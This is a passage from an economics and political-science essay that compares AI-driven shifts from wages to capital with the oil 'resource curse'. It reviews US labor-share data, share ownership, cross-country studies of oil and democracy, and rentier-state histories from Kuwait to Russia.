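Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. They expect a falling labor share to reduce wages directly if companies are gaining income through greater market power. Even if wages rose, they warn, ownership of capital is so uneven that a falling share would increase inequality and might bring political dangers like those in resource-rich countries.

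Restrepo agrees with Autor and Kausik that workers could earn more while receiving a smaller share of income. But higher pay alone would not give workers leverage.

### Two official measures

The United States has two widely quoted measures of how much income goes to workers. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) puts the labor share at 53.0% for the third quarter of 2026, a preliminary figure that the bureau plans to revise on December 8. International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026) reports that employee compensation was 49.6% of gross domestic income (the total income from production in the country) in the same quarter. If the trend continues, 2026 will be the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half of this income.

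| | Labor share | Compensation as a share of gross domestic income |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2026 | 53.0% | 49.6% |
| Coverage | Businesses other than farms, about 76% of GDP | The whole economy |
| Self-employed people | Their estimated pay counts as labor income | Their earnings count in the total but not as compensation |
| Owner-occupied homes | Excluded | The rent that owners could have charged counts in the total |
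| Government and nonprofit organizations | Excluded | Included |

The first measure is higher because the bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same per hour as employees in the same sector, and because it leaves out housing, which generates a lot of income with very little labor. Excluding the government lowers the measure, since much of what the national accounts record as government output is the pay of public employees.

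The labor share falls when productivity grows faster than pay, after adjusting pay for the prices of what businesses produce. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly compensation rose 4.5%, business output prices rose 4.1%, and output per hour rose 2.1%. Subtracting the price and productivity increases from the pay increase shows that the labor share fell by about 1.7%, or almost one percentage point. Consumer prices rose more slowly than business output prices, so the average worker's hourly compensation still bought about 1% more than a year earlier.

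Trelysa Long of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, objects that shareholders do not receive all the income that isn't paid as wages. In *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income*, Long (2026) calculates that wages and salaries rose 68% between early 2015 and early 2026, while taxes on production and imports rose 87% and rental income, including the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves, rose 92%. These figures are a good reason not to count the whole fall in compensation's share of gross domestic income as a gain for companies. But they do not explain away the 113% rise in after-tax profits.

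### How much of the decline came before AI

The labor share stayed near 63% for much of the period after the Second World War. The New York Fed's *The Post-COVID Decline in the Labor Share* (2026) reports that it began a sustained decline in the early 2000s and fell especially sharply during the global financial crisis. Crosby's *A new low for American workers* (2026) puts the share at 63.9% in the first quarter of 2000. It has fallen by about 11 percentage points since then.

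The Bureau of Labor Statistics' indexes of labor costs and prices imply a labor share of about 56.5% in 2017 and 54.7% in early 2024. About two-thirds of the decline since 2000 had happened by 2017, years before ChatGPT, and the share has fallen less than two points since early 2024. These comparisons are approximate because the bureau revises its data. It first put the share for the second quarter of 2026 at 52.8%, but the revised indexes imply about 53.4%.

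Angelo (2026), in *The 45-year decline of the middle class costs you $12,000 a year*, traces the decline in compensation as a share of gross domestic income back to around 1980.

Autor and Kausik list several explanations for the long decline: technological change, globalization, changes in market structure, weaker unions and demographic change. Several of these could have operated together. For example, a company facing foreign competition might automate a factory, and the resulting job losses might weaken the workers' union.

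Part of the decline in labor's share of income may be an effect of the tax code. *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, by the economist Jared Bernstein, describes work by Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick on business owners who changed their companies' legal form to reduce their taxes. A doctor who owns her practice, for example, might take less salary and more profit while doing the same work. Zidar and Zwick attribute about a third of the decline to such changes. Many of these owners have high incomes, so correcting for the effect raises labor's measured share without making income more equal.

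New York Fed economists found that the decline in labor's share of income since the pandemic resembled its path in recoveries from recessions before 2000. The share had fallen 1.6 percentage points below its pre-pandemic level. Almost all of the decline came from industries paying out less of their own output as wages, rather than from activity moving to industries that always paid out less. The same was true around the previous two recessions.

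This is limited evidence against a sudden break caused by AI. The industry comparison stops in 2024 and does not separate AI from other causes. If AI replaced programmers inside software companies, that would also show up as a decline within an industry.

Evidence on jobs also suggests a small effect so far. In a November speech reported in Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers and that AI was adding jobs in some places. He also saw signs that AI was replacing workers in some sectors, especially younger and less experienced ones. If companies cut junior hiring first, as Drago and Laine expect, AI could be affecting the labor share even without mass layoffs.

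If AI caused the entire decline in workers' share of business output since early 2024, it moved less than 2% of that output away from workers. The true figure is probably smaller, because the forces that were reducing workers' share before then have not disappeared. AI's effect could be larger only if something else was raising workers' share over the same period.

### Who owns company shares

A shift of income from labor to capital matters more when capital is unequally owned, as it is in the United States. The Federal Reserve's Distributional Financial Accounts show that in 2025 the wealthiest 1% of households held about half of the corporate shares and mutual funds that households own directly. The next 9% held more than a third, and the poorer half held about 1%.

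If $5 of every $100 of national income moved from wages to shareholders, and households received it in proportion to the shares they own, the poorer half would get back about 5 cents of that $5. Those households would need a much larger stake to make up for any significant loss of wages.

Ownership is somewhat less concentrated than these figures suggest, because the Federal Reserve counts shares in workplace pension plans separately, as pension entitlements. A teacher who owns no shares directly may still depend on a pension fund that owns part of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Including pensions would show wider ownership, but mostly among people with steady and fairly well-paid jobs, since many low-paid workers have no workplace pension.

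Index funds, which buy shares in every company on a list, also give many savers a small stake in AI. The three largest managers of such funds, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together hold roughly a fifth of a typical large US company. The returns belong to the savers, although the managers usually cast the shareholder votes. Ordinary savers generally cannot buy shares in a developer until it lists on a stock exchange, so most of the gains before then go to founders, employees and private investors.

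Ownership of AI capital could be more or less concentrated than ownership of shares in general. A household with an index fund has a stake in Microsoft and Nvidia, but probably little or none in a private developer. The Federal Reserve's figures therefore show roughly who would benefit if AI raised profits across the stock market, but they are a poor guide to who would benefit if a few private companies captured most of the returns.

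### Share-price gains and operating losses

Much of the return on AI so far has come from rising share prices, while OpenAI has been running large losses. If a developer lost $10 billion in a year while investors raised its value from $300 billion to $500 billion, its owners would be $200 billion richer, but none of that gain would count as national income.

The developer's loss reduces total corporate profits, so it slightly raises the measured labor share. The national accounts treat some spending on software and research as investment, which makes the recorded loss smaller than the company reports. Some of the developer's spending also becomes profit for the companies that sell it chips and computing power. AI could therefore be raising capital income at a chip maker while lowering it at a developer.

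Part of this income goes abroad. Fortune (2026) reports that US net imports of the large computers used for AI reached an annual pace of $450 billion in the summer of 2026, up from about $50 billion a year through 2023. Buying an imported server adds nothing to GDP, because the purchase counts as investment but the same amount is subtracted as an import. The server adds to American capital income only once it starts to earn money.

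Share-price gains also weaken another of Long's arguments. She points out that dividends and interest grew by 52% between early 2015 and early 2026, more slowly than wages, and that companies kept most of the growth in profits to reinvest. But those retained profits still belong to the shareholders. If a company invests them well, its shares become more valuable, and the owners can sell some for cash.

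A high share price partly reflects investors' forecasts of future profits. If investors are right about AI, a larger shift of income to capital is still to come. If competition makes AI what Barr called "a cheap and ubiquitous commodity", customers would receive most of the benefit and AI companies' shares would lose value. The evidence therefore supports the first premise better as a prediction than as a description of what AI has already done to US incomes.

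The owners can gain influence before the predicted shift in income happens. A founder with $10 billion in shares can borrow against them to buy a newspaper or finance a political campaign, even if the company has never made a profit. A tax on the company's profits would collect nothing until it became profitable.

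## Cross-country statistics on oil and democracy

Oil gives some governments an income that depends very little on their citizens' work, and Drago and Laine expect AI to do the same for other governments. Political scientists call a state that lives mainly on such income, rather than on taxing its population, a rentier state. The "resource curse" is the broader idea that natural wealth harms a country's government, growth or peace. The part relevant to accountability is the claim that oil makes democracy less likely.

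### Ross's test and three explanations

Specialists on the Middle East had long claimed that oil hinders democracy, but nearly every government in the region was authoritarian, so they had little to compare. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the claim worldwide with data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997. He scored each government from 0 (fully autocratic) to 10 (fully democratic) and measured oil wealth as fuel exports divided by GDP. He tested whether states with large oil exports had lower scores five years later than other states with similar incomes, Muslim population shares and starting scores. He also adjusted for OECD membership, because the rich countries of the OECD are more democratic than most.

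When fuel exports were higher by 14% of GDP (one standard deviation), the democracy score dropped by 0.49 points over five years. By the same estimate, a country with fuel exports of about 45% of GDP, like Kuwait or Nigeria, would lose 1.5 points. Metals and other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other farm products did not reduce democracy. This fits the rentier theory, because farming employs many people and most of the money from it goes to private producers.

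When Ross allowed for the possibility that the Arabian Peninsula is less democratic for reasons other than oil, the estimated effect of oil fell by about 60% but remained statistically significant.

Oil also harmed democracy more in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people that finds an oil field earning $10 billion a year, Ross's model predicts a net loss of 0.93 points if income per person was $800 before the discovery, but only 0.16 points if it was $8,000. He noted that large discoveries had no visible effect on democracy in Norway, Britain or the United States.

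Ross considered three explanations. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and spend generously, which gives people less reason to demand a say in how they are governed (the rentier effect). It can also pay for more soldiers and police (the repression effect). Growth from oil may not draw people into the industrial and service jobs whose specialized skills give workers bargaining power (the modernization effect).

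To test an explanation, he added a measure of it to the model and checked whether the estimated effect of oil shrank. If oil harms democracy by lowering taxes, for example, comparing states with similar taxes should show less harm.

Taxes did best in these tests. States that raised more of their revenue from taxes on income, profits, goods and services were more democratic, and adding taxes to the model shrank the oil effect by 17%. But the link between taxes and democracy disappeared when Ross used tax figures from two or three years earlier. Adding government spending shrank the oil effect by 7%.

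The evidence on repression was weaker. Oil exporters spent more on their armed forces but did not have more soldiers relative to their workforce. Adding military spending to the statistical model reduced the estimated effect of oil on democracy by 6%.

The modernization effect is the closest of the three to the argument about AI, because it concerns the leverage that people get from their jobs. Countries where more men worked in industry or services were more democratic. But Ross had data on jobs for at most 76 countries, and among those countries oil had no significant link with democracy for jobs to explain. Measures of schooling made no significant difference. His results are therefore better evidence that oil and autocracy go together than evidence of why they do.

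### Comparing a country with others or with its own past

Ross mentioned in a footnote that the oil effect lost its statistical significance when he used country fixed effects, a method that compares each country only with its own baseline. Ten years later, this result had become the main point of dispute.

An invented example shows why the two kinds of comparison can disagree. One country strikes oil in 1975 and its neighbor does not. Their democracy scores, this time out of 100, develop like this:

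| | 1975 | 2000 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with oil | 10 | 30 | +20 |
| Country without oil | 40 | 75 | +35 |

If we compare the two countries in 2000, oil seems to have lowered the oil country's score by 45 points. But that country already scored 30 points lower before anyone found oil, perhaps because it had an absolute monarchy and no tradition of parliaments. A researcher who cannot measure that history will attribute its effects to oil, an error called omitted-variable bias.

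If we compare the oil country with its own past, oil seems to have added 20 points. This comparison removes the effect of the country's distant history, which was the same in both years, but ignores whatever was making countries in general more democratic. Subtracting the neighbor's change from the oil country's change gives an effect of −15 points. This is correct if the oil country would have gained as much as its neighbor without oil, but nobody can observe what it would have gained.

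Reverse causation is also possible, since autocracy might make countries depend on oil. A dictator might pump oil faster to pay the army, or scare away other industries so that little else is left to export. Ross's 2001 measure, which was based on exports, had a related weakness, as *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?* (Ross 2015), a review of the research, explains. Poor countries export fuel that they cannot afford to burn. The United States produced more oil per person than Nigeria but used it at home, so the measure made Nigeria look rich in oil and the United States look poor in it. Many later studies used the value of oil production per person instead.

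On the whole, though, reverse causation seems to weaken the correlation between oil and autocracy. Oil companies explore less and extract more slowly in countries with undemocratic institutions and conflict, because investments there are risky. Rich democracies receive about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometer as developing countries. So if oil had no effect on politics, we should find less of it in autocracies than in democracies.

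### No curse before about 1980

In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to deal with omitted history by following countries over long periods, in some cases from 1800. Of the 53 countries they examined that relied on oil or minerals, only eight became less democratic as their resource income rose, while 19 became more democratic and 26 showed no clear pattern.

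Haber and Menaldo also ran a model of 163 countries from 1800 to 2006, with fixed effects for each country and each year. They found no sign that oil income reduced democracy. Their estimates imply that an extra $1,000 of oil income per person would eventually raise a country's democracy score, but only by about 0.6 points out of 100.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reproduced this result from the same data but disputed what it meant. One of their objections was that the study of 53 countries had no control group. The oil states among them did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but states without oil did so much faster, as in the invented example. This objection does not apply to the larger model, which included countries without oil.

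Their other objection, which applies to both, is that most of the years since 1800 contain no information about oil states, because there were none. No country produced $100 of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918. Only four did in 1949, and 49 did in 2006. And until the 1970s, a few Western companies kept most of the rents from oil in developing countries. Governments then seized the companies' assets or renegotiated their contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974.

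Andersen and Ross therefore looked at the periods before and after 1980 separately. The table gives the chance that a country would become democratic in any one year.

| | Without oil | With oil |
|---|---|---|
| **Oil income above $100 per person** | | |
| 1940–1980 | 1.67% | 1.74% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.70% | 1.56% |
| **Oil income above $500 per person** | | |
| 1940–1980 | 1.66% | 1.90% |
| 1981–2002 | 3.51% | 0.74% |

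At the rates in the last row, an autocracy without major oil income would have about an even chance of becoming democratic within 20 years, while one with major oil income would have about a one-in-seven chance.

The table doesn't adjust for other differences between countries, so Andersen and Ross also returned to statistical models with fixed effects and let the effect of oil change after a certain year. When they set that year to 1980, an extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's score by one point out of 100 over five years. When they set it to 1984, the same increase lowered the score by 4.7 points.

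If the extra income lasted, the loss would grow, because about 60% of any difference in score carries over from one five-year period to the next. The coefficients for 1980 imply an eventual loss of about 2.5 points. Andersen and Ross give a long-run loss of only 0.6 points, but this is less than the loss after the first five years, which is impossible if the loss grows over time.

The result depends somewhat on when the later period begins. In the version of the model that follows countries from year to year, oil's overall effect after 1980 was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but it was clearly negative when the later period began two or more years after 1980. According to Ross's 2015 review, Wright and co-authors independently found the same pattern, with oil wealth deterring democratic transitions between 1980 and 2007 but not between 1947 and 1979. They also found that an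 important part of Haber and Menaldo's analysis left out 51 autocracies, including every oil-rich state that had never become democratic.

It is less certain that nationalization caused the change. Andersen and Ross think it did but say they cannot prove it without better data on when each government gained control of its oil. Another possible explanation is that a wave of democratization began to reach many autocracies in the same period. Before then, few dictatorships of any kind were falling, so it would have been hard to detect that oil was keeping some of them in place, and part of the effect could be older than it looks.

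Oil also explains little of the overall variation in democracy. Andersen and Ross estimate that even after 1984, it accounted for about 3% of the variation in democracy scores within oil-producing countries. Oil may considerably reduce the chance of a transition to democracy even if most political changes in a country have other causes.

### Pooled results and better revenue data

Studies of oil and democracy have reached conflicting results. *Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link that was too large to dismiss. The link varied between regions of the world and between countries with different institutions. A country's broader economic and political institutions seemed to matter more to the link than whether the country had been democratic before.

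Pooling studies reduces chance errors, but it cannot remove a bias that the studies share. For example, Lall (2016) pointed out that researchers usually drop a country from the sample for any year in which some of its data are missing. Authoritarian states have more gaps, so the samples contain too many democracies. Ross had the same problem in 2001, when he could use only 2,183 of a possible 3,752 observations.

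Some researchers still find no effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent used several methods for analyzing data over time and found no robust long-run effect of oil rents per person on political rights, civil liberties or Polity, the democracy index most of these studies use.

Studies of oil and democracy disagree partly because they test different claims. Several studies that found no effect tested whether a change in oil income leads to a change in democracy soon afterwards. The usual claim is that a government with a high oil income year after year is more likely to remain autocratic. This can be true even if short-term changes have no effect, because many oil states save money in good years and spend it in bad ones, so a sudden fall in the oil price need not weaken the ruler at once. Studies that examined both found that high levels of oil income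 hindered democracy and that short-term increases had no consistent effect. If AI revenue worked in a similar way, we could learn little about its political effects from a few years of high tax receipts from AI companies.

Another part of the disagreement comes from poor data. The rentier theory is about the money that reaches the government, but governments often hide or misreport it, so most researchers have used the value of oil production or exports instead. In *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018) used a new dataset of government revenues to test directly whether democracy depends on where a government gets its money. They found a large resource curse with a wide range of methods, and it came from government revenue rather than from the country's resource income. According to Ross's review, the link in the study's earlier 2014 version was strong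 with methods that capture long-term differences and fairly weak with those that capture short-term changes.

This is the best cross-country support for the idea that a government's source of revenue affects how it treats its citizens. It suggests that who receives the money matters. AI profits that stay with companies and their investors might not affect democracy as oil revenue does, because the government would still need other taxpayers. The evidence doesn't establish that citizens demand less because they pay less tax, since governments can also use the same revenue to buy off opponents or pay for police.

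Taxing those profits would raise the different problem of how to classify the revenue. Ross's 2001 data grouped taxes on profits with taxes on wages and sales, as the kind of revenue associated with democracy. In such data, a government funded by taxes on a few AI developers would therefore look like an ordinary tax-funded state, even if most of its citizens paid no tax. We cannot tell from these studies whether it would behave like one.

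### Lasting autocracies and failing democracies

Oil and democracy could be negatively linked because oil helps autocracies survive or because it causes democracies to fail. The second possibility is more worrying for rich democracies that start to earn large revenues from AI, but the evidence for it is much weaker.

The evidence on autocracies is fairly consistent. Ross's 2015 review covers 104 countries that were autocratic in 1960 or when they later became independent. By 2008, none with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had made a successful transition to democracy. Other studies in the review found that oil keeps individual autocrats in office longer, reduces press freedom in autocracies, and helps autocratic governments fend off rivals who would replace them with another autocracy.

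Researchers disagree about oil's effect on democracies. The review cites four studies in which oil made democracies more stable or more democratic. Five others found no evidence that it stabilized democratic governments or their leaders. Two more concluded that oil supports rich democracies with strong institutions but contributes to the breakdown of accountability in poorer or weaker ones. Andersen and Ross describe the research as showing that oil has no average effect on democracies. Studies that average over all countries therefore understate oil's effect on autocracies.

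Oil might even help democracy by making the rich less afraid of it. The political scientist Thad Dunning argues that in very unequal countries, wealthy elites resist democracy because they expect voters to take their property. They have less to fear if the government has oil money to spend. Dunning thinks this is why oil seemed to help democracy in Latin America but not elsewhere. Kevin Morrison similarly found that both democracies and autocracies were more stable when they had more revenue from sources other than taxes. Autocracies used the money to increase social spending, while democracies used it to cut taxes on elites.

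In a democracy with a large income from AI, that would mean peace between voters and the rich, which is not the same as accountability. The owners of AI capital would have less reason to attack elections that no longer threatened their wealth, but voters would have accepted smaller contributions from them.

A democracy can also become less accountable without failing. Seven studies in Ross's review looked at regions or towns within Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and the United States, and all found that windfalls helped elected local officials stay in office. Most of the windfalls came from oil or minerals, but in Argentina and one of the Brazilian studies they came from the national government. That Brazilian study also found that the extra money led to less educated candidates for mayor and to more corruption, as measured by random government audits. In mineral-rich parts of India, rising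 world mineral prices led to more victories by candidates with criminal records.

Elections continued in all these places, so a national democracy score would barely have reflected the change. Long terms in office do not prove bad government, since voters may have been pleased with officials who had more to spend. The corruption in Brazil is harder to dismiss, and it suggests that when money comes from elsewhere, voters can keep their right to vote politicians out but use it less effectively.

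These local results are probably a better guide than the national ones to what AI revenue could do to a rich democracy. They come from places that already held elections, and some come from the United States, which has a large and varied economy. However, national courts, police and newspapers can still watch the officials of a town that receives a windfall, whereas a national government that received one would have influence over some of those institutions.

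### Few rich democracies, and no companies

The national data include very few countries like those where AI developers are based. In Ross's 2001 list of the 25 states most reliant on fuel exports, the only long-established rich democracies were Norway, where those exports were 13.5% of GDP, and the Netherlands, where they were 3.1%. A finding of no average effect is therefore weak reassurance, because so few cases could not reveal a moderate risk. The decline in oil's effect at higher incomes is more encouraging, but it comes from a model fitted mostly to poorer countries.

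The scores also measure the accountability of governments, not companies. The index Ross used records how a country chooses its chief executive, whether elections are competitive, and whether other institutions can constrain that person's power. A country could keep a perfect score even if its regulators stopped asking AI developers difficult questions and its legislators stopped summoning them.

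Private companies, rather than governments, collect most of the rents from AI today, as they did from oil before 1970. Andersen and Ross found no harm to democratic transitions in that earlier period. Yet very favorable contracts let the oil companies keep most of the income from other countries' oil. This suggests that the host governments had little power over the companies, a weakness that a democracy index does not measure.

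## Histories of states that live on resource income

Unlike cross-country averages, country histories show how a government behaves when it no longer depends on its citizens for money. The governments of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Venezuela and Botswana have all relied largely on revenue from oil or diamonds, but their citizens have had very different amounts of power.

### The rentier state

The economist Hossein Mahdavy introduced the modern idea of a rentier state in 1970, in a paper about Iran. Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani developed it in a 1987 book on the Arab world. Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, gave such a state four features:

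1. Rent dominates the economy. Every economy has some rent, so this is a matter of degree.
2. The rent comes from abroad.
3. Only a few people help to produce it, while everyone else distributes or spends it.
4. The government receives most of it.

According to Beblawi's figures, oil supplied more than 90% of government revenue in the Arab oil states, but no more than 3% of workers produced or distributed it.

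The second feature is a problem for the comparison with AI. Beblawi pointed out that rent from inside a country can last only if other people there are producing something, whereas rent from abroad can support a country that produces little else. If an AI developer made huge profits from business customers in its own country, it would create a class of rentiers but not a rentier state. A small country would come much closer to being a rentier state if its data centers served mainly foreign customers and its government took most of the profit.

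Beblawi thought that people who pay virtually no taxes are "far less demanding in terms of political participation". Governments also used resource income to win loyalty. In the early 1950s, the ruler of Kuwait began buying land from prominent families at prices that had little to do with its market value. Kuwait later reserved shares in new companies for its citizens, and those who didn't want the shares made money from their citizenship by selling their rights to the shares, using their citizenship certificates as proof.

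He also expected the same people to end up controlling both the rent and the government. The few who controlled the rent might use it to seize political power, or the political elite might take the rent from them.

### Opposition in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia fits Beblawi's definition of a rentier state, but oil money did not prevent opposition there. Okruhlik (1999), in *Rentier Wealth, Unruly Law, and the Rise of Opposition*, argued that the ruling family created much of its own opposition by how it spent the money. During the oil boom, the family filled a huge new bureaucracy with people from Najd, the central region where it had the most support, and gave contracts to businessmen from the same region. Many of these officials and businessmen knew each other or were related, and they resisted together when oil income fell and the family tried to restructure the economy.

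Spending on religion also backfired. Hoping to strengthen its religious legitimacy, the government kept funding Islamic universities in the mid-1980s while it cut other programs. The universities, which had libraries, computers and fax machines, became the center of early opposition to the ruling family.

The Shia minority in Saudi Arabia's Eastern Province is a difficult case for the idea that people gain influence by being needed. Shia workers helped run the oil industry that funded the state, yet their region had few schools and hospitals. It took riots in 1979 and 1980 to get the government to spend oil money on developing the region.

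Opposition did not make Saudi Arabia's rulers accountable, however. After militants seized the Grand Mosque in Mecca in 1979, the ruling family promised a consultative assembly and an end to the princes' business dealings. According to Okruhlik, King Fahd instead gave more power to the religious police. Saudis made demands and sometimes won money or policy changes, but no institution could question the princes and remove them from office.

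### Kuwait's parliament

Kuwait's National Assembly could pass laws and summon ministers for questioning, according to the Arab Reform Initiative's *With Parliamentary Suspension, Kuwait Has More to Gain Than Lose* (2024). Michael Herb, in *The Wages of Oil*, treats it as the most influential parliament in the oil-rich Gulf monarchies.

Kuwait's Assembly used these powers to resist a value-added tax and prevent cuts to public-sector wages and subsidies, according to *Debt, Decree, and Development* (2025) from FPRI, a US think tank. The Assembly also demanded concessions before approving the emir's choice of crown prince. Between 2020 and 2024, Kuwait had ten cabinet resignations and four parliamentary elections.

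Kuwaiti ministers were therefore at least partly accountable in Bovens's sense, even though citizens paid almost no tax. This is good evidence against the simplest version of rentier theory, in which people who contribute nothing to the budget have no say over it.

The Assembly's priorities reflected how Kuwaitis earn their living. According to *The Wages of Oil*, most citizens who work for a wage in Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) have well-paid government jobs, while foreigners do most of the private-sector work. Kuwaiti voters therefore have a lot to lose from cuts in public pay and little to gain when private companies grow. The UAE, which has no comparable parliament, has moved ambitiously to diversify its economy. If citizens came to live on AI-funded payments, they might similarly use their votes to defend those payments and take less interest in how AI developers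 behaved.

The Assembly was also easy to close. The Soufan Center, a security research organization, notes long suspensions in 1976–81 and 1986–92. On May 10, 2024, five weeks after an election that the opposition won, Emir Mishal al-Ahmad al-Sabah dissolved the Assembly and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. International IDEA's *Kuwait's Emir dissolves parliament and suspends part of the Constitution* (2024) reports that his decree gave legislative power to the emir and the government. The emir said the country needed a comprehensive review of its democratic process.

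Kuwait still had no parliament in September 2026. In August, the government took away naturalized citizens' right to vote or run for office, as the Arab Times' *Naturalized Kuwaitis lose vote or poll run* (2026) reported. The changes also expanded the grounds for revoking citizenship, according to The National's *Kuwait approves citizenship law amendments stripping naturalised citizens of political rights* (2026). People whose citizenship is revoked stand to lose the health care, housing and government jobs that come with it.

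In September, Kuwait's Court of Cassation sentenced at least five former members of the Assembly to prison terms of between one and three years. The charges included challenging the emir's powers and spreading false news, and many of the cases concerned social media posts. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Kuwait* (2026) describes the cases as part of a continuing campaign against former members.

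Kuwait's Emir Mishal had oil revenue, so he could close the Assembly without losing his income. An emir who relied on taxes might have needed the Assembly's help to raise money. This fits rentier theory, but oil revenue can't be the whole explanation, because Kuwait also lived on oil during the decades when the Assembly was open.

### Venezuela, Botswana and the fear of redistribution

Venezuela was a democracy for four decades while it lived on oil. It stayed democratic in the 1960s and 1970s, when coups ended democracy in much of South America. Its oil revenue fell sharply in the 1980s, and its democracy became less stable. Hugo Chávez, who won the presidency in 1998, concentrated power in his hands, and the country became an autocracy under his successor, Nicolás Maduro. A US raid removed Maduro in January 2026. Kaire (2026), in *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, warned that Maduro's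 removal might give insiders from his regime more influence.

Dunning argues in *Crude Democracy* that oil had helped to keep Venezuela democratic before Chávez, whose rule might otherwise look like a delayed effect of the resource curse. In his model, a wealthy elite decides whether to support a coup. A coup would end taxes on the rich, but if it failed, the plotters could go to prison or into exile.

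Oil money makes the rich less afraid that voters will tax them, but it also makes the government a more valuable prize, since whoever controls it controls the oil money.

An invented example shows when each effect is stronger. Suppose a coup has an expected cost of 30 to the rich. If they took over, they would pay no tax, keep half the oil income, and spend the other half on soldiers and supporters. In a democracy, voters want a fixed amount of public spending and tax the rich only for what oil doesn't cover.

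| Country | Oil income | Tax on the rich in a democracy | Gain from a coup | Worth the cost of 30? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unequal | 0 | 40 | 40 | Yes |
| Very unequal | 30 | 10 | 10 + 15 = 25 | No |
| Very unequal | 80 | 0 | 0 + 40 = 40 | Yes |
| More equal | 0 | 10 | 10 | No |
| More equal | 30 | 0 | 0 + 15 = 15 | No |
| More equal | 80 | 0 | 0 + 40 = 40 | Yes |

In the very unequal country, a moderate oil income protects democracy because it replaces a heavy tax on the rich. The more equal country had little tax to replace, so the same income makes a coup more attractive, though still not worth the risk. A very large oil income makes a coup worthwhile in both countries.

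These results fit Dunning's argument that resource income is more likely to support democracy if the rest of the economy is highly unequal, and if the country does not depend too heavily on the resource. He found that, within Bolivia, Chile, Ecuador and Venezuela, democracy was more stable when resource income was higher.

Dunning applies the same explanation to Botswana, which has large diamond deposits. Most of its diamonds lie in underground pipes that are expensive to mine, so a few large mines produce them and the government can easily collect the rent. Governments collect much less from diamonds scattered along riverbeds, because anyone with a shovel can dig for them. Botswana has held regular elections since independence in 1966, and in 2024 voters removed the party that had governed the whole time.

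Many writers credit Botswana's success to good institutions that predated the diamonds, as they do with Norway and its oil. Dunning thinks the diamonds themselves helped. Botswana had both advantages, so its history alone cannot settle the question.

Dunning's argument is less reassuring when applied to AI. In his model, resource rent spares the rich from redistribution because it goes straight to the government. AI profits go to private owners, some of whom are among the richest people in the world, so taxing those profits is the kind of redistribution a wealthy elite might resist. Landowners and bankers might welcome a tax on AI developers if it reduced their own taxes, but the developers' founders probably would not. Like the elite in Dunning's model, they would have to choose between accepting the tax and spending money to avoid it, though in a rich democracy they would be more likely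 to fund a political campaign than a coup.

Public ownership of AI capital would be closer to Dunning's model. But if the rich accepted democracy only because AI income kept their taxes low, their support could weaken when that income fell, as it did in Venezuela when oil income fell.

### Private oil in the former Soviet Union

Oil states usually own their oil, but AI developers have private owners, so the closest parallel is a country whose oil is privately owned. Jones Luong and Weinthal (2012), in *The Myth of the Resource Curse*, argue that other researchers blamed oil for problems that came from state ownership. Most studies covered the late 1960s to the early 1990s, when governments in developing countries owned most of the oil industry. Because ownership hardly varied, researchers missed its effect. This fits Andersen and Ross's finding that oil did little harm to democracy before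 governments took control of the oil.

When the Soviet Union collapsed, five countries with oil and gas inherited the same system of state ownership. Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan kept both ownership and control. Azerbaijan kept ownership but let foreign companies run much of the industry. Kazakhstan turned to foreign private owners and Russia to domestic ones.

Turkmenistan came closest to the traditional picture of a rentier state. Its president, Saparmurat Niyazov, gave people free gas, electricity and water so that they would "feel the support of the state". Jones Luong and Weinthal (2012) point out in *Two Versions of Rentierism* that foreign oil companies were eager to invest in both Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan, so a lack of foreign interest does not explain why the two governments kept control.

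The argument for private ownership of oil companies is that it leads owners and the government to bargain over taxes. If officials run the oil company, they can take money from it without clear tax rules. Private owners want to know in advance what they will owe, and a government that cannot just take their profits wants a reliable way to collect revenue. If the owners are domestic, neither side can easily walk away, so both have a reason to agree on formal rules. In this account, Russia's private oil companies helped produce a clearer tax system in the early 2000s.

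Foreign owners lose bargaining power once they have invested. A company can demand good terms before it drills, but it cannot move the wells, so the government can later insist on a larger share of the income. Scholars call this the obsolescing bargain.

Khanna (2020), in *Does Oil Ownership Affect Institutions?*, found some evidence from 38 oil-rich developing countries that private ownership led to better institutions than state ownership did. But critics have questioned the classification of the post-Soviet cases and whether ownership shapes institutions or institutions shape ownership.

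Russia is the most disputed case. In a review, the political scientist Miriam Lowi asked whether its oil was ever really in domestic private hands. Jones Luong and Weinthal took up the question in their *Response to Miriam R. Lowi's review of Oil Is Not a Curse* (2013). Private ownership proved fragile. In 2003, the authorities arrested Mikhail Khodorkovsky, the main owner of the oil company Yukos, and a state company later acquired most of its assets. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* notes that oil prices rose after 1998 as Vladimir Putin centralized power and the Kremlin regained control of national television. The political elite had taken the rent from private owners, one of the two outcomes that Beblawi expected.

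Ownership may also be a result of politics rather than a cause. Zakirov argues in *From market to the state* that rulers in Russia and Kazakhstan pushed out private owners to protect their own power. Seidimbek attributes Kazakhstan's reliance on foreign companies to geology, because its oil fields were hard to exploit without foreign money and technology. If something such as a ruler's insecurity affects both ownership and institutions, the two will be correlated even if neither causes the other.

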